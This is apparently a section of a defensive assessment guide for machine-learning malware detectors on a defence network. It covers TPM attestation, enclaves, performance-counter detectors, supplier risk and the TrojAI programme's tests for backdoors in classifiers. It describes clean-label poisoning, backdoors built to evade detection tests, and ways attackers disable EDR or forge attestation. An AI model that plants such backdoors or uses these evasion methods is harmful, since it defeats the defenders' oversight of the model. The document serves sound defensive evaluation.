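Criminals now routinely disable endpoint detection and response (EDR) products. Help Net Security's *EDR killers are now standard equipment in ransomware attacks* reported in March 2026 that the security company ESET had tracked nearly 90 tools in active use for this purpose. Ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, typically gain high privileges, run one of these tools and then start encrypting. The tool gives them a short, reliable period without interference, so they do not have to keep altering their malware to evade detection, and the detection model's resistance to evasion hardly matters.

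Other companies also describe ransomware groups disabling EDR products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (2026) covers a July report by the security company Halcyon, which found that leading groups now do this as standard practice. Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) links four groups to more than half of all ransomware incidents and lists blocking EDR among their shared methods. Center for Internet Security's *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026) cites an assessment by Cisco's research team that one group's tool can disable more than 300 products.

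All these figures come from companies that sell security products, and none gives the share of attempts that succeed. The figure of 300 products describes a tool's capability rather than its recorded use. *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats* (Apostol, 2026) says that attackers used disabling tools more often while the share of organisations hit by ransomware fell in 2025. The reports also concern criminals who reveal themselves by encrypting files. A foreign intelligence service that wants to stay on a network for years has reason to leave the detector looking as if it works normally, so counts of disabled products probably understate the problem for defence users.

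### Measured boot

A compromised kernel can falsely report that it is intact, so evidence about the kernel has to come from outside it. Measured boot uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that holds keys and a set of registers. Each piece of software hashes the next piece and sends the hash to the TPM before running that piece.

The chain starts with a small piece of firmware (software built into the computer) that ordinary programs cannot change. This piece measures the rest of the firmware, which then measures the boot loader. The boot loader measures the kernel, and so on to the first drivers (programs that run inside the kernel, often to control a device). A malicious boot loader cannot prevent its own measurement, because the firmware records its hash in the module before running it.

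Software cannot write a chosen value into one of these boot registers. It can only extend the register, and only a restart returns it to its starting value:

new value = hash(old value joined to measurement)

A real module uses a hash such as SHA-256, which produces 256 bits. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a toy hash that joins two two-digit numbers, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. If the register holds 21 and the next measurement is 46, the joined number is 2146 and the new value is 12. The table shows how one register changes during a normal start and during a start with an altered boot loader.

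| Component | Measurement | Register in a normal start | Register with the altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Boot loader | 46 (altered: 47) | 12 | 13 |
| Kernel | 65 | 04 | 07 |
| Detector's early driver | 58 | 70 | 79 |

The kernel and the driver are the same in both cases, but the register ends at 79 instead of 70. Measuring the driver before the kernel would also change the result, to 56. An attacker could defeat the toy hash by adding a later component whose measurement brings the register back to 70. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

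A verifier, a server elsewhere on the network, then sends the workstation a fresh random number, and the module signs that number together with the register values. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and the values. The random number prevents an intruder from recording a good report and sending it again later. The workstation also sends a log of the individual measurements, and the verifier repeats the extensions to check that they produce the signed value. In the example, the log would show 47 where the verifier expected 46, which identifies the boot loader as the changed component.

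The verifier must also know which signing key belongs to which workstation, or an infected computer could forward the verifier's request to a healthy one and return that computer's response. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) advises operators to create an identity key in each computer's TPM when they deploy the computer. This key cannot be moved to another device.

Finding the expected values is harder than checking them. According to NSA, few vendors publish the hashes of their components, although a standard format for signed lists exists. Operators can instead record the values from a new workstation and watch for changes, which is practical because boot components seldom change. But if that workstation arrived with malicious firmware, the firmware's hash will be recorded as an expected value. Updates also change the values. If a firmware update reaches 5,000 workstations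 overnight and operators have not worked out the new values beforehand, the verifier will report 5,000 mismatches, and a real intrusion could easily be mistaken for a mismatch caused by the update.

The Trusted Platform Module only records measurements, so a workstation with the wrong values will start normally unless something else stops it. Secure Boot, a separate firmware feature, can block components that lack a trusted signature or an approved hash. It cannot report to an outside verifier, so NSA treats the two as complementary. An assessor needs to see the actual Secure Boot settings because some configurations skip checks to start faster.

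### From the kernel to the model file

Measured boot normally finishes before the detector's main program, the agent, starts. On Windows, a security vendor can supply an early-launch driver, which starts before other companies' drivers. It classifies each later boot driver as good, bad or unknown, and Windows decides whether to load the driver. The early-launch driver checks only what loads during startup, so it does not protect against a malicious driver loaded afterwards.

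Windows can then run the agent as a protected process. Other programs cannot stop a protected process or write to its memory, even with administrator rights, and the process loads only code with an approved signature. The kernel enforces these restrictions, so an attacker who can run code in the kernel can remove them.

Attackers therefore usually reach the kernel through drivers. Windows requires drivers to be signed, but a signature shows who published a driver, not whether it has a flaw. Huntress lists the use of legitimate drivers with known flaws among the methods the four groups share. Windows can block a list of such drivers and use a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, to check code before it enters the kernel. ESET's *The EDR Killer Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes blocking vulnerable drivers as crucial but "not a silver bullet", because a human attacker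 will try another method if one driver is blocked. A defence network with a few standard workstation models can go further and allow only the drivers those models need. Microsoft has also been working to move security products out of the kernel since a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers in July 2024.

The usual boot measurements leave out the agent and the model because they are ordinary files. Linux can optionally hash files when programs open them and extend a register with the results. NSA describes a similar arrangement for an agent that checks software against vendors' lists, in which the system measures the agent periodically and records the hash in the module. NSA says this use depends on further work by industry.

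The measurements for a malware detector should cover the program, the model file, the thresholds, the signature database and the list of files that pass unchecked, because most ways to weaken the detector leave the program itself unchanged. Adding one entry to the list of unchecked files can help an intruder as much as replacing the model. Vendors may change some of these files every day. Whoever approves a new model under NSPM-11 can record its hash at the same time, so that the verifier has the expected value before the first workstation receives the update. The supplier's signature can't replace this record, because it shows where the model came from and not which version the network approved.

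### What an attestation proves

An attestation proves that a module holding a particular key received certain measurements (hashes) in a certain order since the last restart. If the first component in the chain was sound, the computer loaded bytes with those hashes.

A model can match its expected hash and still classify software incorrectly. The hash will match even if the supplier delivered the model with a backdoor, or if the model misses half of all new malware.

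An attestation also does not show that memory stayed intact. Suppose a workstation starts cleanly at 8:00 and an intruder uses a flaw in an approved driver to alter the kernel at 10:00. A report signed at 10:05 will contain the same boot values as one signed at 8:05. Measuring the agent again would catch a careless intruder, but an intruder who controls the kernel could present the original file for measurement while an altered copy runs. NSA lists continuous integrity monitoring as a future use of platform modules. In November 2024 it found no product that combined device identities, signed reports and vendors' reference hashes to control access to a network. Its open-source tool, HIRS, could report changes but could not make access decisions by itself.

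### Running the model in an enclave

An enclave is an area of memory that the processor isolates from the operating system, including the kernel. The processor measures the code loaded into the enclave and can sign a report of that measurement. Unlike measured boot, a working enclave protects the model inside it from changes after startup. It can also keep the model's parameters secret, which makes it harder for an attacker to develop malware against an exact copy of the model.

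However, the enclave cannot read the disk directly. The kernel still delivers the files and acts on the verdicts, so a compromised kernel can substitute a harmless file, ignore the verdict or never run the enclave. Enclaves are more useful on a server that receives files over an encrypted connection from a mail gateway or a file store, because the workstation's kernel is then not involved. They give little protection to a detector that has to watch programs on the same computer.

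The drawbacks depend on the design. Each move into or out of an Intel SGX enclave takes thousands of processor cycles, so it is faster to score a whole file in one visit than in several. Early versions of SGX had 128 megabytes of protected memory, enough for 500 small decision trees but too little for a large neural network. Later server processors have far more. However, Intel dropped SGX from its new desktop processors in 2021, so many of the 50,000 workstations would probably lack it. Newer designs, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine, so developers have less software to rewrite but must trust the operating system inside it.

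In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks that put a device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM, led from KU Leuven in Belgium, defeated SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with the older DDR4 memory, using a device that cost about $50. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered an SGX attestation key from a DDR4 server. TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5 memory and to TDX and SEV-SNP, with equipment costing less than $1,000. The theft of an attestation key is especially serious because the thief can sign convincing reports for an enclave that does not exist.

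Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such physical attacks. For a server in a guarded room, the remaining danger comes mainly from insiders and from tampering before delivery. An official should not rely on an enclave's report from a computer that an opponent could capture or borrow, such as one in a vehicle or a remote office.

### Detectors built on performance counters

Some researchers proposed moving detection beneath the operating system. Processors contain performance counters, registers that count events such as completed instructions, failed memory-cache lookups and wrongly predicted branches. Engineers use them to find out why a program is slow. In 2013, Demme, Maycock and colleagues suggested in *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters* that the counts could also reveal malware. They expected variants of one malware family to do similar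 work and so produce similar counts, however much the attacker rearranged the code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, partly funded the research.

They sampled the counters every 25,000 or 50,000 processor cycles while running 503 malicious and 210 benign programs on Android and Linux, and trained several kinds of model on the counts. The models detected some mobile malware with nearly 90% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 3%. At a false-alarm rate of 10% or less, they flagged 96.6% of the threads (separately scheduled parts of a program) from one large malware family but only two of eight from another. The models were worse at detecting rootkits, which hide an intruder by changing how other programs behave, because these changes barely affect the counts.

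The proposed secure hardware would run the detector with little help from the operating system, but the experiment collected its data through a module in the Linux kernel. The experiment tested whether counts carry information about malware and left open whether a detector using them would still work if the kernel were compromised.

In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) also disputed the detection results. They objected in principle because counters record what the processor does, while whether a program is malicious often depends on something no counter records. For example, ransomware and a privacy tool both encrypt files but differ in who holds the key. They ran 962 malicious and 962 benign programs on ordinary Windows computers. On programs absent from training, their best model, a large set of decision trees, found 78.4% of the malware,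 and 84.4% of the programs it flagged were malicious.

Because the test set was half malware, those two figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 15%:

0.784 × (1 − 0.844) / 0.844 ≈ 0.145

The analysts in the illustrative deployment can tolerate a false-alarm rate of about 0.03%. Zhou and colleagues argued that a detector of this kind would wrongly flag 264 of the 1,323 programs in a standard Windows 7 installation, but they mistook the share of alerts that are wrong for the share of benign programs flagged. A false-alarm rate of 14.5% gives about 190 programs, which is still far too many.

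Zhou and colleagues have weaker support for their criticism that earlier work looked better than it was because runs of the same program appeared in both training and testing. In one comparison, a neural network's combined score for detection and precision fell from 78.8% to 35.7% when they separated the programs properly, but over 1,000 repetitions the averages hardly differed, at 74.0% and 73.7%. Their account of the 2013 study is also incomplete, because Demme and colleagues did test on different variants where a family had more than one. The case against counters therefore depends mostly on the error rates, and partly on a test in which Zhou and colleagues combined ransomware with the text editor Notepad++ and all their models missed it.

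Hardware performance counters can give different counts on identical runs, and a variation of 1–5% can spoil a model. *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*, by Das, Werner and colleagues, reviewed 41 security papers that used counters and found that only four acknowledged this variation. It also showed that an adversary can manipulate the counters to get past some defences. Software must configure existing counters from inside the kernel, so an attacker with kernel access could presumably reconfigure them. Zhu, Yarom and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, were similarly doubtful about using counters to detect attacks that steal secrets through the processor's cache, and judged most of the promising results unlikely to carry over to realistic conditions.

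The critics themselves wrote in *A Cautionary Tale* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) that many later studies avoided the faults they had named. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026, first presented in 2024) addressed the practical problem that processors can track only a handful of events at once. It reported that combining several models let a detector with two counters outperform single models with eight by up to 10%. But even with 16 counters, one of the neural networks was 82.3% accurate on a balanced dataset, well below the accuracy needed for automatic blocking.

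Putting the model into a chip would not make it safe from interference either. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated fault at one point in a decision-tree detector cut the share of malware it found from 97.0% to 36.9%. Such a fault could come from ageing, a manufacturing defect or deliberate interference with the chip's power supply. The simulation included files from the model's training set and did not involve a physical chip, so it shows how sensitive the design is to faults, not how easily an attacker could exploit them. About half the possible faults in that detector barely changed its overall error rates, so an operator watching those rates would not notice them.

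Counters may still be useful as one signal among several. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system that reads them only after a static check has marked a program as suspicious. At that stage, a fast sign of heavy encryption could save files. No result so far justifies using counters as the main detector on a defence network.

### What the Pentagon and the NSA use platform modules for

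Since 2014, Department of Defense Instruction 8500.01 has required the department's components to buy computers with Trusted Platform Modules. The department's configuration rules cover two uses of the module, neither of which checks the malware detector. The module must protect users' login credentials on centrally managed computers, and it can protect the keys that encrypt the disk, although other forms of disk encryption are also acceptable.

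NSA recommends three more uses: identifying each device, checking that the hardware matches what the supplier shipped, and watching for changes in boot measurements. It has not made them mandatory because some could make computers unavailable when a mission needs them. It lists software auditing, continuous monitoring and the automatic admission of new computers to a network among future uses. NSA also states that buying a computer with a module satisfies the instruction, even if the organisation never uses the module. Compliance therefore does not show that anyone collects or checks attestations.

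The type of module affects how far its evidence can be trusted. A separate chip often has better protection against tampering, but someone with physical access may be able to read the data it exchanges with the processor, including the disk key. NSA advises adding a PIN. A module built into the processor is harder to eavesdrop on but may have a lower security rating. A virtual module with no link to security hardware does not satisfy the Pentagon's instruction.

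ExecutiveGov's *NSA Cybersecurity Guidance Recommends TPM Requirements for Government NSS* reports that NSA wants departments outside the Pentagon to require trusted platform modules (TPMs) in their national security systems too. NSA's September 2023 guidance describes acceptance tests that use platform certificates, signed records of a computer's components when it left the factory. Buyers may have to ask for these certificates when they order.

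### Checks for the assessor

An assessor can test most of this on a few isolated workstations, with the network's operators and the vendor informed.

1. Compare the verifier's records with the inventory. If 50,000 workstations exist and 46,000 send valid reports, the other 4,000 need an explanation.
2. Check a new delivery against its platform certificates and the order before anyone connects it to the network.
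3. Install a different approved version of one boot component, restart, and see whether the verifier identifies the component and whether anyone acts on the report.
4. Send the verifier an old report. It should reject the report because the random number is wrong.
5. Replace the model file with an earlier version, then add a harmless entry to the list of unchecked files. Record how long each change takes to raise an alert.
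6. Have a red team try to stop the agent with administrator rights. Whether or not it succeeds, shut the agent down and time how long the central server takes to report its silence, because a disabled agent cannot raise the alarm itself.
7. Inspect the Secure Boot, driver-blocking and kernel-protection settings on 300 workstations chosen at random. If 1% of the network had the wrong settings, a sample of this size would include at least one such workstation with a probability of about 95%.
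8. Where the design includes an enclave, ask who can physically reach the server and what the detector does if the enclave stops responding.

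## Checking the supplier, the training data and the trained model

Attestation can show that each workstation loaded the approved model, but someone still has to decide whether the model should have been approved. The supplier may answer to a hostile government, the training data may contain files that an attacker planted, or an insider may have added a backdoor before delivery. It is best to check the supplier first, because that takes the least work and the other checks are unnecessary if the supplier fails.

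### Why the United States excluded Kaspersky

The exclusion of Kaspersky, a security company based in Moscow, is the best-documented case of a government rejecting a malware detector because of who makes it. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01, which gave civilian federal agencies 30 days to find the company's products on their networks and 60 days to plan their removal, which was to begin after 90 days. The directive did not cover national security systems, so it would not have applied to the illustrative network. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018, Congress barred the whole federal government, including national security systems, from using Kaspersky products from 1 October 2018. In June 2024 the Commerce Department extended the exclusion to private customers by prohibiting new sales in the United States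 from 20 July and updates from 29 September.

In 2017, Homeland Security cited ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let intelligence agencies compel a company's help and intercept communications crossing Russian networks. It also argued that the Russian government could exploit antivirus software's broad access to files and high privileges, with or without the company's cooperation. The Commerce Department made similar arguments in 2024, adding that Kaspersky could install malicious software or withhold updates, and that other companies built Kaspersky's software into products sold under their own names.

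Kaspersky denied helping any government with espionage. It offered its source code for outside review and moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland. It challenged the directive and the act in court, and lost in 2018. After the 2024 decision, the company said the Commerce Department had relied on the geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns instead of evaluating its products. Kaspersky had proposed that a trusted third party verify its products, but the department judged such measures insufficient.

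Kaspersky had a point, because the government never published proof that the company had misused its products. But the decision did not depend on past misuse. A source code review would not cover the next update, and Russian law would still apply to the company's staff.

Good detection could not answer the objection either. In October 2017 newspapers reported that Russian hackers had obtained secret NSA files through Kaspersky software on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky said that its product had correctly recognised NSA hacking tools as malware and uploaded the archive containing them for analysis, and that its chief executive had then ordered staff to delete the copy. Even if that account is complete, the product, working as designed, delivered classified material to a foreign company.

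For the 50,000 workstations, the assessor should ask which country's laws bind the people who build the model, which files leave the network, and whose detection engine is inside the product. NSPM-11's limits on vendor control raise similar questions about American vendors. A list of banned companies can't replace these questions because it includes only companies that officials have already investigated.

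### Where the files and labels come from

An honest supplier can still train on bad data, because no company finds all its malware by itself. Vendors gather files from customers' machines, exchanges with competitors, decoy computers that attract attacks, and public services such as VirusTotal. Analysts can examine only a small share by hand, so most labels come from rules that combine other products' verdicts, such as the five-product rule used for EMBER2024.

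Some of these verdicts are not independent of each other. Zhu, Shi and colleagues recorded the daily verdicts of 65 products on more than 14,000 files for a year (*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, 2020). Requiring a minimum number of votes made the labels more stable, but some groups of products agreed so closely that their votes should not be counted separately. For example, if three of five products license the same engine, their five votes amount to three opinions.

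An attacker can poison training data without false labels. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who can submit files to a shared feed but cannot control their labels. The attacker submits benign files that carry a chosen pattern, and every antivirus product correctly labels them benign. A model trained on enough of these files learns to treat the pattern as a sign of benign software, so it may later miss malware that carries it. The attack worked against classifiers of Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. EMBER2024's label rule and 30-day wait would not stop it, because the labels are correct.

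An attacker may need to plant only a small number of files. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites successful poisoning of other kinds of model at rates as low as 0.005% of the training data, which would be 100 files in a collection of two million. Poisoning a malware classifier may take more, but even 20,000 planted files would be only 1% of such a collection, too few to find by casual inspection.

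### Provenance records, component inventories and signatures

A provenance record shows where a training file came from, when the developer obtained it, how it was labelled, and who has changed it since. If a feed is found to be compromised, the developer can use the record to find every file from that feed and retrain without them. The developer can also check whether suspiciously many files came from one source, such as an anonymous account that submitted 4,000 of the benign files. But the record cannot show that a file is harmless, because the planted files that Severi and colleagues describe could have complete and accurate records.

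A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the parts of a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats, now have fields for models and datasets. An inventory can show that a detector contains an engine from an excluded company, a file parser with a known flaw, or a model that the supplier adapted from someone else's. But the supplier writes the inventory and may leave things out. The assessor can compare the software entries with the installed files, but cannot easily verify an entry that names a dataset, because the training data is not in the product.

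A supplier can hash the finished model file and sign the hash with a private key, and the customer checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since someone with the private key signed it. It doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the file before then. In 2020 intruders broke into the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and added malicious code to an update before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and its signature was valid. A model would pass the same check if an intruder added a backdoor before the supplier signed it.

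A customer who suspects that a model was tampered with before it was signed has to examine the model itself. The largest public test of whether such an examination can reveal tampering is Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

### How TrojAI tested malware classifiers

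The TrojAI programme began in 2020 and published its final report, by Reese and colleagues, in January 2026. It considered a customer who receives a finished model and can read its weights, the internal numbers set during training, but cannot see how the supplier trained it. The programme asked research teams to build software that would automatically find backdoors, which it called trojans.

The evaluators trained 19,264 models during the programme and put backdoors into about half. They organised the work in rounds, each with its own task and set of models. In a typical round, the teams received some models, were told which ones had backdoors, and used them to develop their software. They then sent the software to NIST, which ran it on hidden models using machines without an internet connection. For each hidden model, the software returned a probability that the model contained a backdoor.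 The programme started with image recognition and later added language models, game-playing agents and models for cybersecurity.

The table shows the malware datasets. The average sizes come from dividing the storage that Reese and colleagues report by the number of models.

| Task | Source of the files | Type of model | Models | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a PDF file malicious or benign | Contagio collection: 10,982 malicious and 9,000 benign files | Neural networks of 2 to 7 layers, using 135 features | 360 | 0.2 MB |
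| Label an Android app malicious or benign | DREBIN collection: 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps from 2010 to 2012 | Small neural networks, using a reduced set of yes-or-no features | 360 | 8 MB |
| Label a network session as botnet control traffic or benign | USTC-TFC2016 collection | Image-recognition networks that read the first 784 bytes as a 28 × 28 picture | 144, then a revised set of 480 | 61 MB |
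| Identify the packer that compressed or encrypted a malicious Windows program | Part of the MalDICT-Packer collection | MalConv, reading raw bytes | 1,044 | 3 MB |

The last task differs from malware detection because all the Windows files were malicious and the model had to name the packer. The backdoor made it more likely to name the wrong one, which could mislead an analyst but would not by itself let malware through.

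The evaluators poisoned the PDF and network models with the kind of attack that Severi and colleagues studied, in which benign training files carry the trigger and keep their correct labels. They also used only triggers that a real file, app or network packet could carry, so the test is more realistic than one that changes a model's input numbers freely.

About half the models across the programme had a backdoor. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) gives exactly half for the 120 PDF models released to the teams, and the separate holdout entry gives the same share for another 120 that the evaluators kept back. For the Android models, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) mentions only "a known percentage".

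### How the evaluators scored the software

The programme first used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If the software gives probability q to the correct answer, the penalty is −ln q, so lower scores are better. Software that always answers 50% scores 0.69. Teams adjusted their probabilities to avoid heavy penalties, which did little to improve their ability to find backdoors. The evaluators later made the area under the curve (AUC) their main measure.

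The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen model with a backdoor gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three models with backdoors score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, and the backdoored model scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

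AUC measures how well the software ranks models, but someone still has to choose the score at which to reject one. AUC does not depend on the proportion of models that contain backdoors, so it is a fair way to compare methods but a poor guide to how often an alarm will be correct.

### What the weights revealed

Weight analysis is a way to check a model's weights for traces of a backdoor without running the model. A team at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley computed statistics for each layer, such as the largest and smallest weights, their average and spread, and measures of their structure. The team then trained a second classifier on the statistics of models already known to be clean or backdoored. The method is fast, taking 613 seconds for all the models in the PDF round, or about five seconds each if the run covered 120 models.

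The team's AUC was 0.99 in round 12 (the PDF models), 0.99 in round 17 (probably the Android models) and 0.72 in round 18 (probably the network models). NIST's dataset entries identify the round 12 models. The results table labels rounds 17 and 18 only as the second and third malware rounds, so their models are inferred from the dates. The Android and network datasets were the only new ones between the rounds of August 2023 and April 2024.

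If half the hidden PDF models had backdoors, there were 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, and an AUC of 0.99 means the method ranked about 36 of them wrongly. On the network models, it would have ranked more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly. Its cross-entropy there was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The ranking was still better than chance, but the method often gave a high probability to the wrong answer, so a customer who read its output as a probability would have been badly misled.

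Model size may explain part of the drop. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked less well on larger models, where many tiny changes can add up to a backdoor without any one standing out. The network models were the largest of the malware classifiers, and the first version of that dataset gave teams only 48 training examples, compared with 120 for the PDF and Android models. Reese and colleagues caution that architecture and the number of statistics also affect the result.

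The choice of method mattered as much as the dataset. In the same PDF round, a team at SRI International reached an AUC of 0.67 with summaries of the weights, 0.80 with the raw weights, and 0.91 when it measured how the weights would respond to altered inputs. A Boston University team reached 0.99 by analysing which input features most affected each model's decisions. Before the Android round, the evaluators tried an existing method, which scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on the most difficult type of backdoor. A supplier's statement that its model "passed a backdoor scan" therefore means little unless the supplier names the scanning method and the kinds of backdoor that method was tested on.

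### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to recover a trigger from a model's behaviour by searching for a small change that makes the model switch its answer on many different inputs. A clean model should need larger or more varied changes, so an unusually small and reliable change may be the trigger.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. In their comparison of results, SRI's software reached an AUC of 0.99 on the Android models and 0.71 on the February 2024 network models, almost the same as weight analysis. Both methods did much worse on the network models even though they work differently, so the difficulty probably lay in the models or their triggers. The comparison does not include the PDF models or the packed Windows programs.

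The method's main advantage for an assessor is that it can produce a candidate trigger, which others can check, whereas weight analysis returns only a score. A laboratory can test whether the trigger makes the detector miss malware, and the assessor can ask the supplier to explain it.

However, the search takes much more computing. In a round on models that locate objects in pictures, existing tools averaged about 50 hours per model, while the programme allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most likely targets. That shortcut relied on features of object-recognition models, and Reese and colleagues found that methods generally needed substantial rework for each new field. Malware adds another difficulty because changing the wrong byte may stop a program from working. A search that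 ignores this can return triggers that no attacker could use.

### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a suspect model can be expensive, so TrojAI's second phase, from 2022, also studied removal. Some methods reject or clean suspicious inputs, and others change the model. The evaluators scored the results with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀ × A₁ / A₀

S is the attack's success rate on inputs that carry the trigger, A is accuracy on normal inputs, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. If a repair cuts S from 90% to 18% and A from 95% to 93%, the fidelity is 0.80 × 0.98, or about 0.78.

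The programme's two removal datasets contained only image classifiers and language models, so the results do not show whether removal works on a malware detector. On image classifiers, SRI's best method scored at least 0.94. A simple method that deletes suspicious weights scored 0.52 and left clean models only 51% accurate, so an unnecessary repair can badly damage a clean model. The best score on language models was also about 0.52.

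A repaired detector could have high fidelity and still produce too many false alarms for the illustrative deployment. If a repair made the detector flag one more benign file in every 100, fidelity would barely change, but the network would get about 100,000 extra false alarms a month, and its analysts can handle about 3,000. Anyone who repairs a detector therefore needs to measure its error rates again from the beginning.

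In an interview before the final report, the programme's manager, Kristopher Reese, called distillation a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers (SIGNAL Media, *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*). Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the suspect one. But the final report describes complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may keep part of the backdoor. Malware classifiers of the size that TrojAI tested take little compute to train, so retraining on checked data is usually a better choice than repair.

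### From the competition to a purchased detector

TrojAI showed that backdoors in small malware classifiers can leave traces that software detects very reliably. Several differences make the same success less likely with a commercial product.

The largest obstacle is the supply of example models. The Berkeley team had 120 PDF models already labelled as clean or backdoored, all similar to the models it was tested on. A customer usually receives one model. To repeat the method, the customer would need the supplier's architecture and comparable training data, and would have to train dozens of clean models and dozens of backdoored ones. Some methods need fewer examples. One reached an AUC above 0.95 with 20 training models, but those models classified small pictures of clothing.

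TrojAI studied neural networks, but many malware detectors use decision trees, including the one trained on EMBER2024. Decision trees have no layers of weights to summarise, so the AUC of 0.99 does not show whether anyone could find a backdoor in them. The customer may also be able to inspect only the part of a commercial detector that runs on the workstation.

The datasets were old, with Android apps from 2010 to 2012 that predate many techniques used in current malware. Their age matters less than it would in a study of malware detection rates, because the question was whether a backdoor can be detected from the model's weights. But old collections can be easy to classify, and the Android networks were 99% accurate. Reese and colleagues argue that a simple task leaves spare capacity in which a backdoor can hide, while a demanding task makes it easier to detect. Modern malware is harder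 to classify, which should make a backdoor easier to find, but modern detectors may be larger, which could leave it more room to hide. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

TrojAI's software also tended to depend on details of the round its developers had tuned it for. When the evaluators ran image-recognition entries on models from other image rounds, several that had done well in their own round did poorly. Changes in learning rate or length of training also affected results. A supplier has no reason to train its model the way TrojAI did, so the software may work less well on that model.

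An attacker who knows about these tests can also design a backdoor to pass them. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor for Android classifiers that protects only the attacker's own malware, even if other malicious files carry the trigger. It escaped tests that had caught earlier backdoors. Weaker backdoors may also be harder to find, and an intelligence service that can try several times may be content with one that works only occasionally. The TrojAI evaluators tried the four best entries from one language-model round on backdoors that worked less consistently. All four had perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones in the original round, but the worst did little better than guessing on the new models. In another language-model round, performance fell only slightly.

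Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test can find by querying the model. For some kinds of model, inspecting the weights would not reveal it either. Nobody has shown such a backdoor in a commercial malware detector, but the proof means that a clean test result can never rule one out.

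Tests can also flag models that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often contain "natural trojans", shortcuts learned from ordinary training data that an attacker can exploit like a backdoor. The antivirus engine that Hoffman described, whose model associated certain character sequences with benign files, appears to have had one. A natural trojan is as real a weakness for the network's defenders as a planted one, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone judging the supplier, and a high suspicion score can't show which kind the model has.

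### How often an alarm would be right

TrojAI's even split between clean models and models with backdoors was sensible for comparing methods, but real suppliers presumably deliver far fewer backdoors. Suppose that 1 in 100 supplied models has one, and that a test finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
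| Models with a backdoor | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean models | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. In a competition where half the models had backdoors, about 95% of the same test's alarms would be correct. The share of commercial detectors with backdoors is unknown. If it were 1 in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

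A pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940, provided that the test finds 90% of the backdoors this supplier's enemies would use. That condition is the weak point, because the testers measured the 90% on backdoors they built themselves.

A second test can make an alarm more credible. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 81 models with a backdoor and about 25 clean ones would fail both tests, so about 77% of these alarms would be correct. In practice the mistakes will probably overlap, because a natural shortcut in a clean model can set off both tests. It is better to use a different kind of test, such as trigger inversion after weight analysis, and to have a laboratory try any candidate trigger on isolated machines.

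An official should treat a first alarm as a reason to delay the model and question the supplier, but not to accuse anyone. The official can require the supplier to produce its data records, retrain without the doubtful sources and submit the new model to the same tests. Most of these checks are impossible without access to the weights, so the purchaser needs to secure that access in the contract.

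Few network operators could afford to build the reference models for every vendor and every update. SIGNAL Media reports that Reese hoped for an independent organisation that would test AI models much as Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical goods, and the final report recommends a dedicated testing team or certification body. For malware detectors, such a body could train reference models once for each common architecture and use them for many customers. It would have to keep the models secure, because an attacker who had them could practise evading the test.

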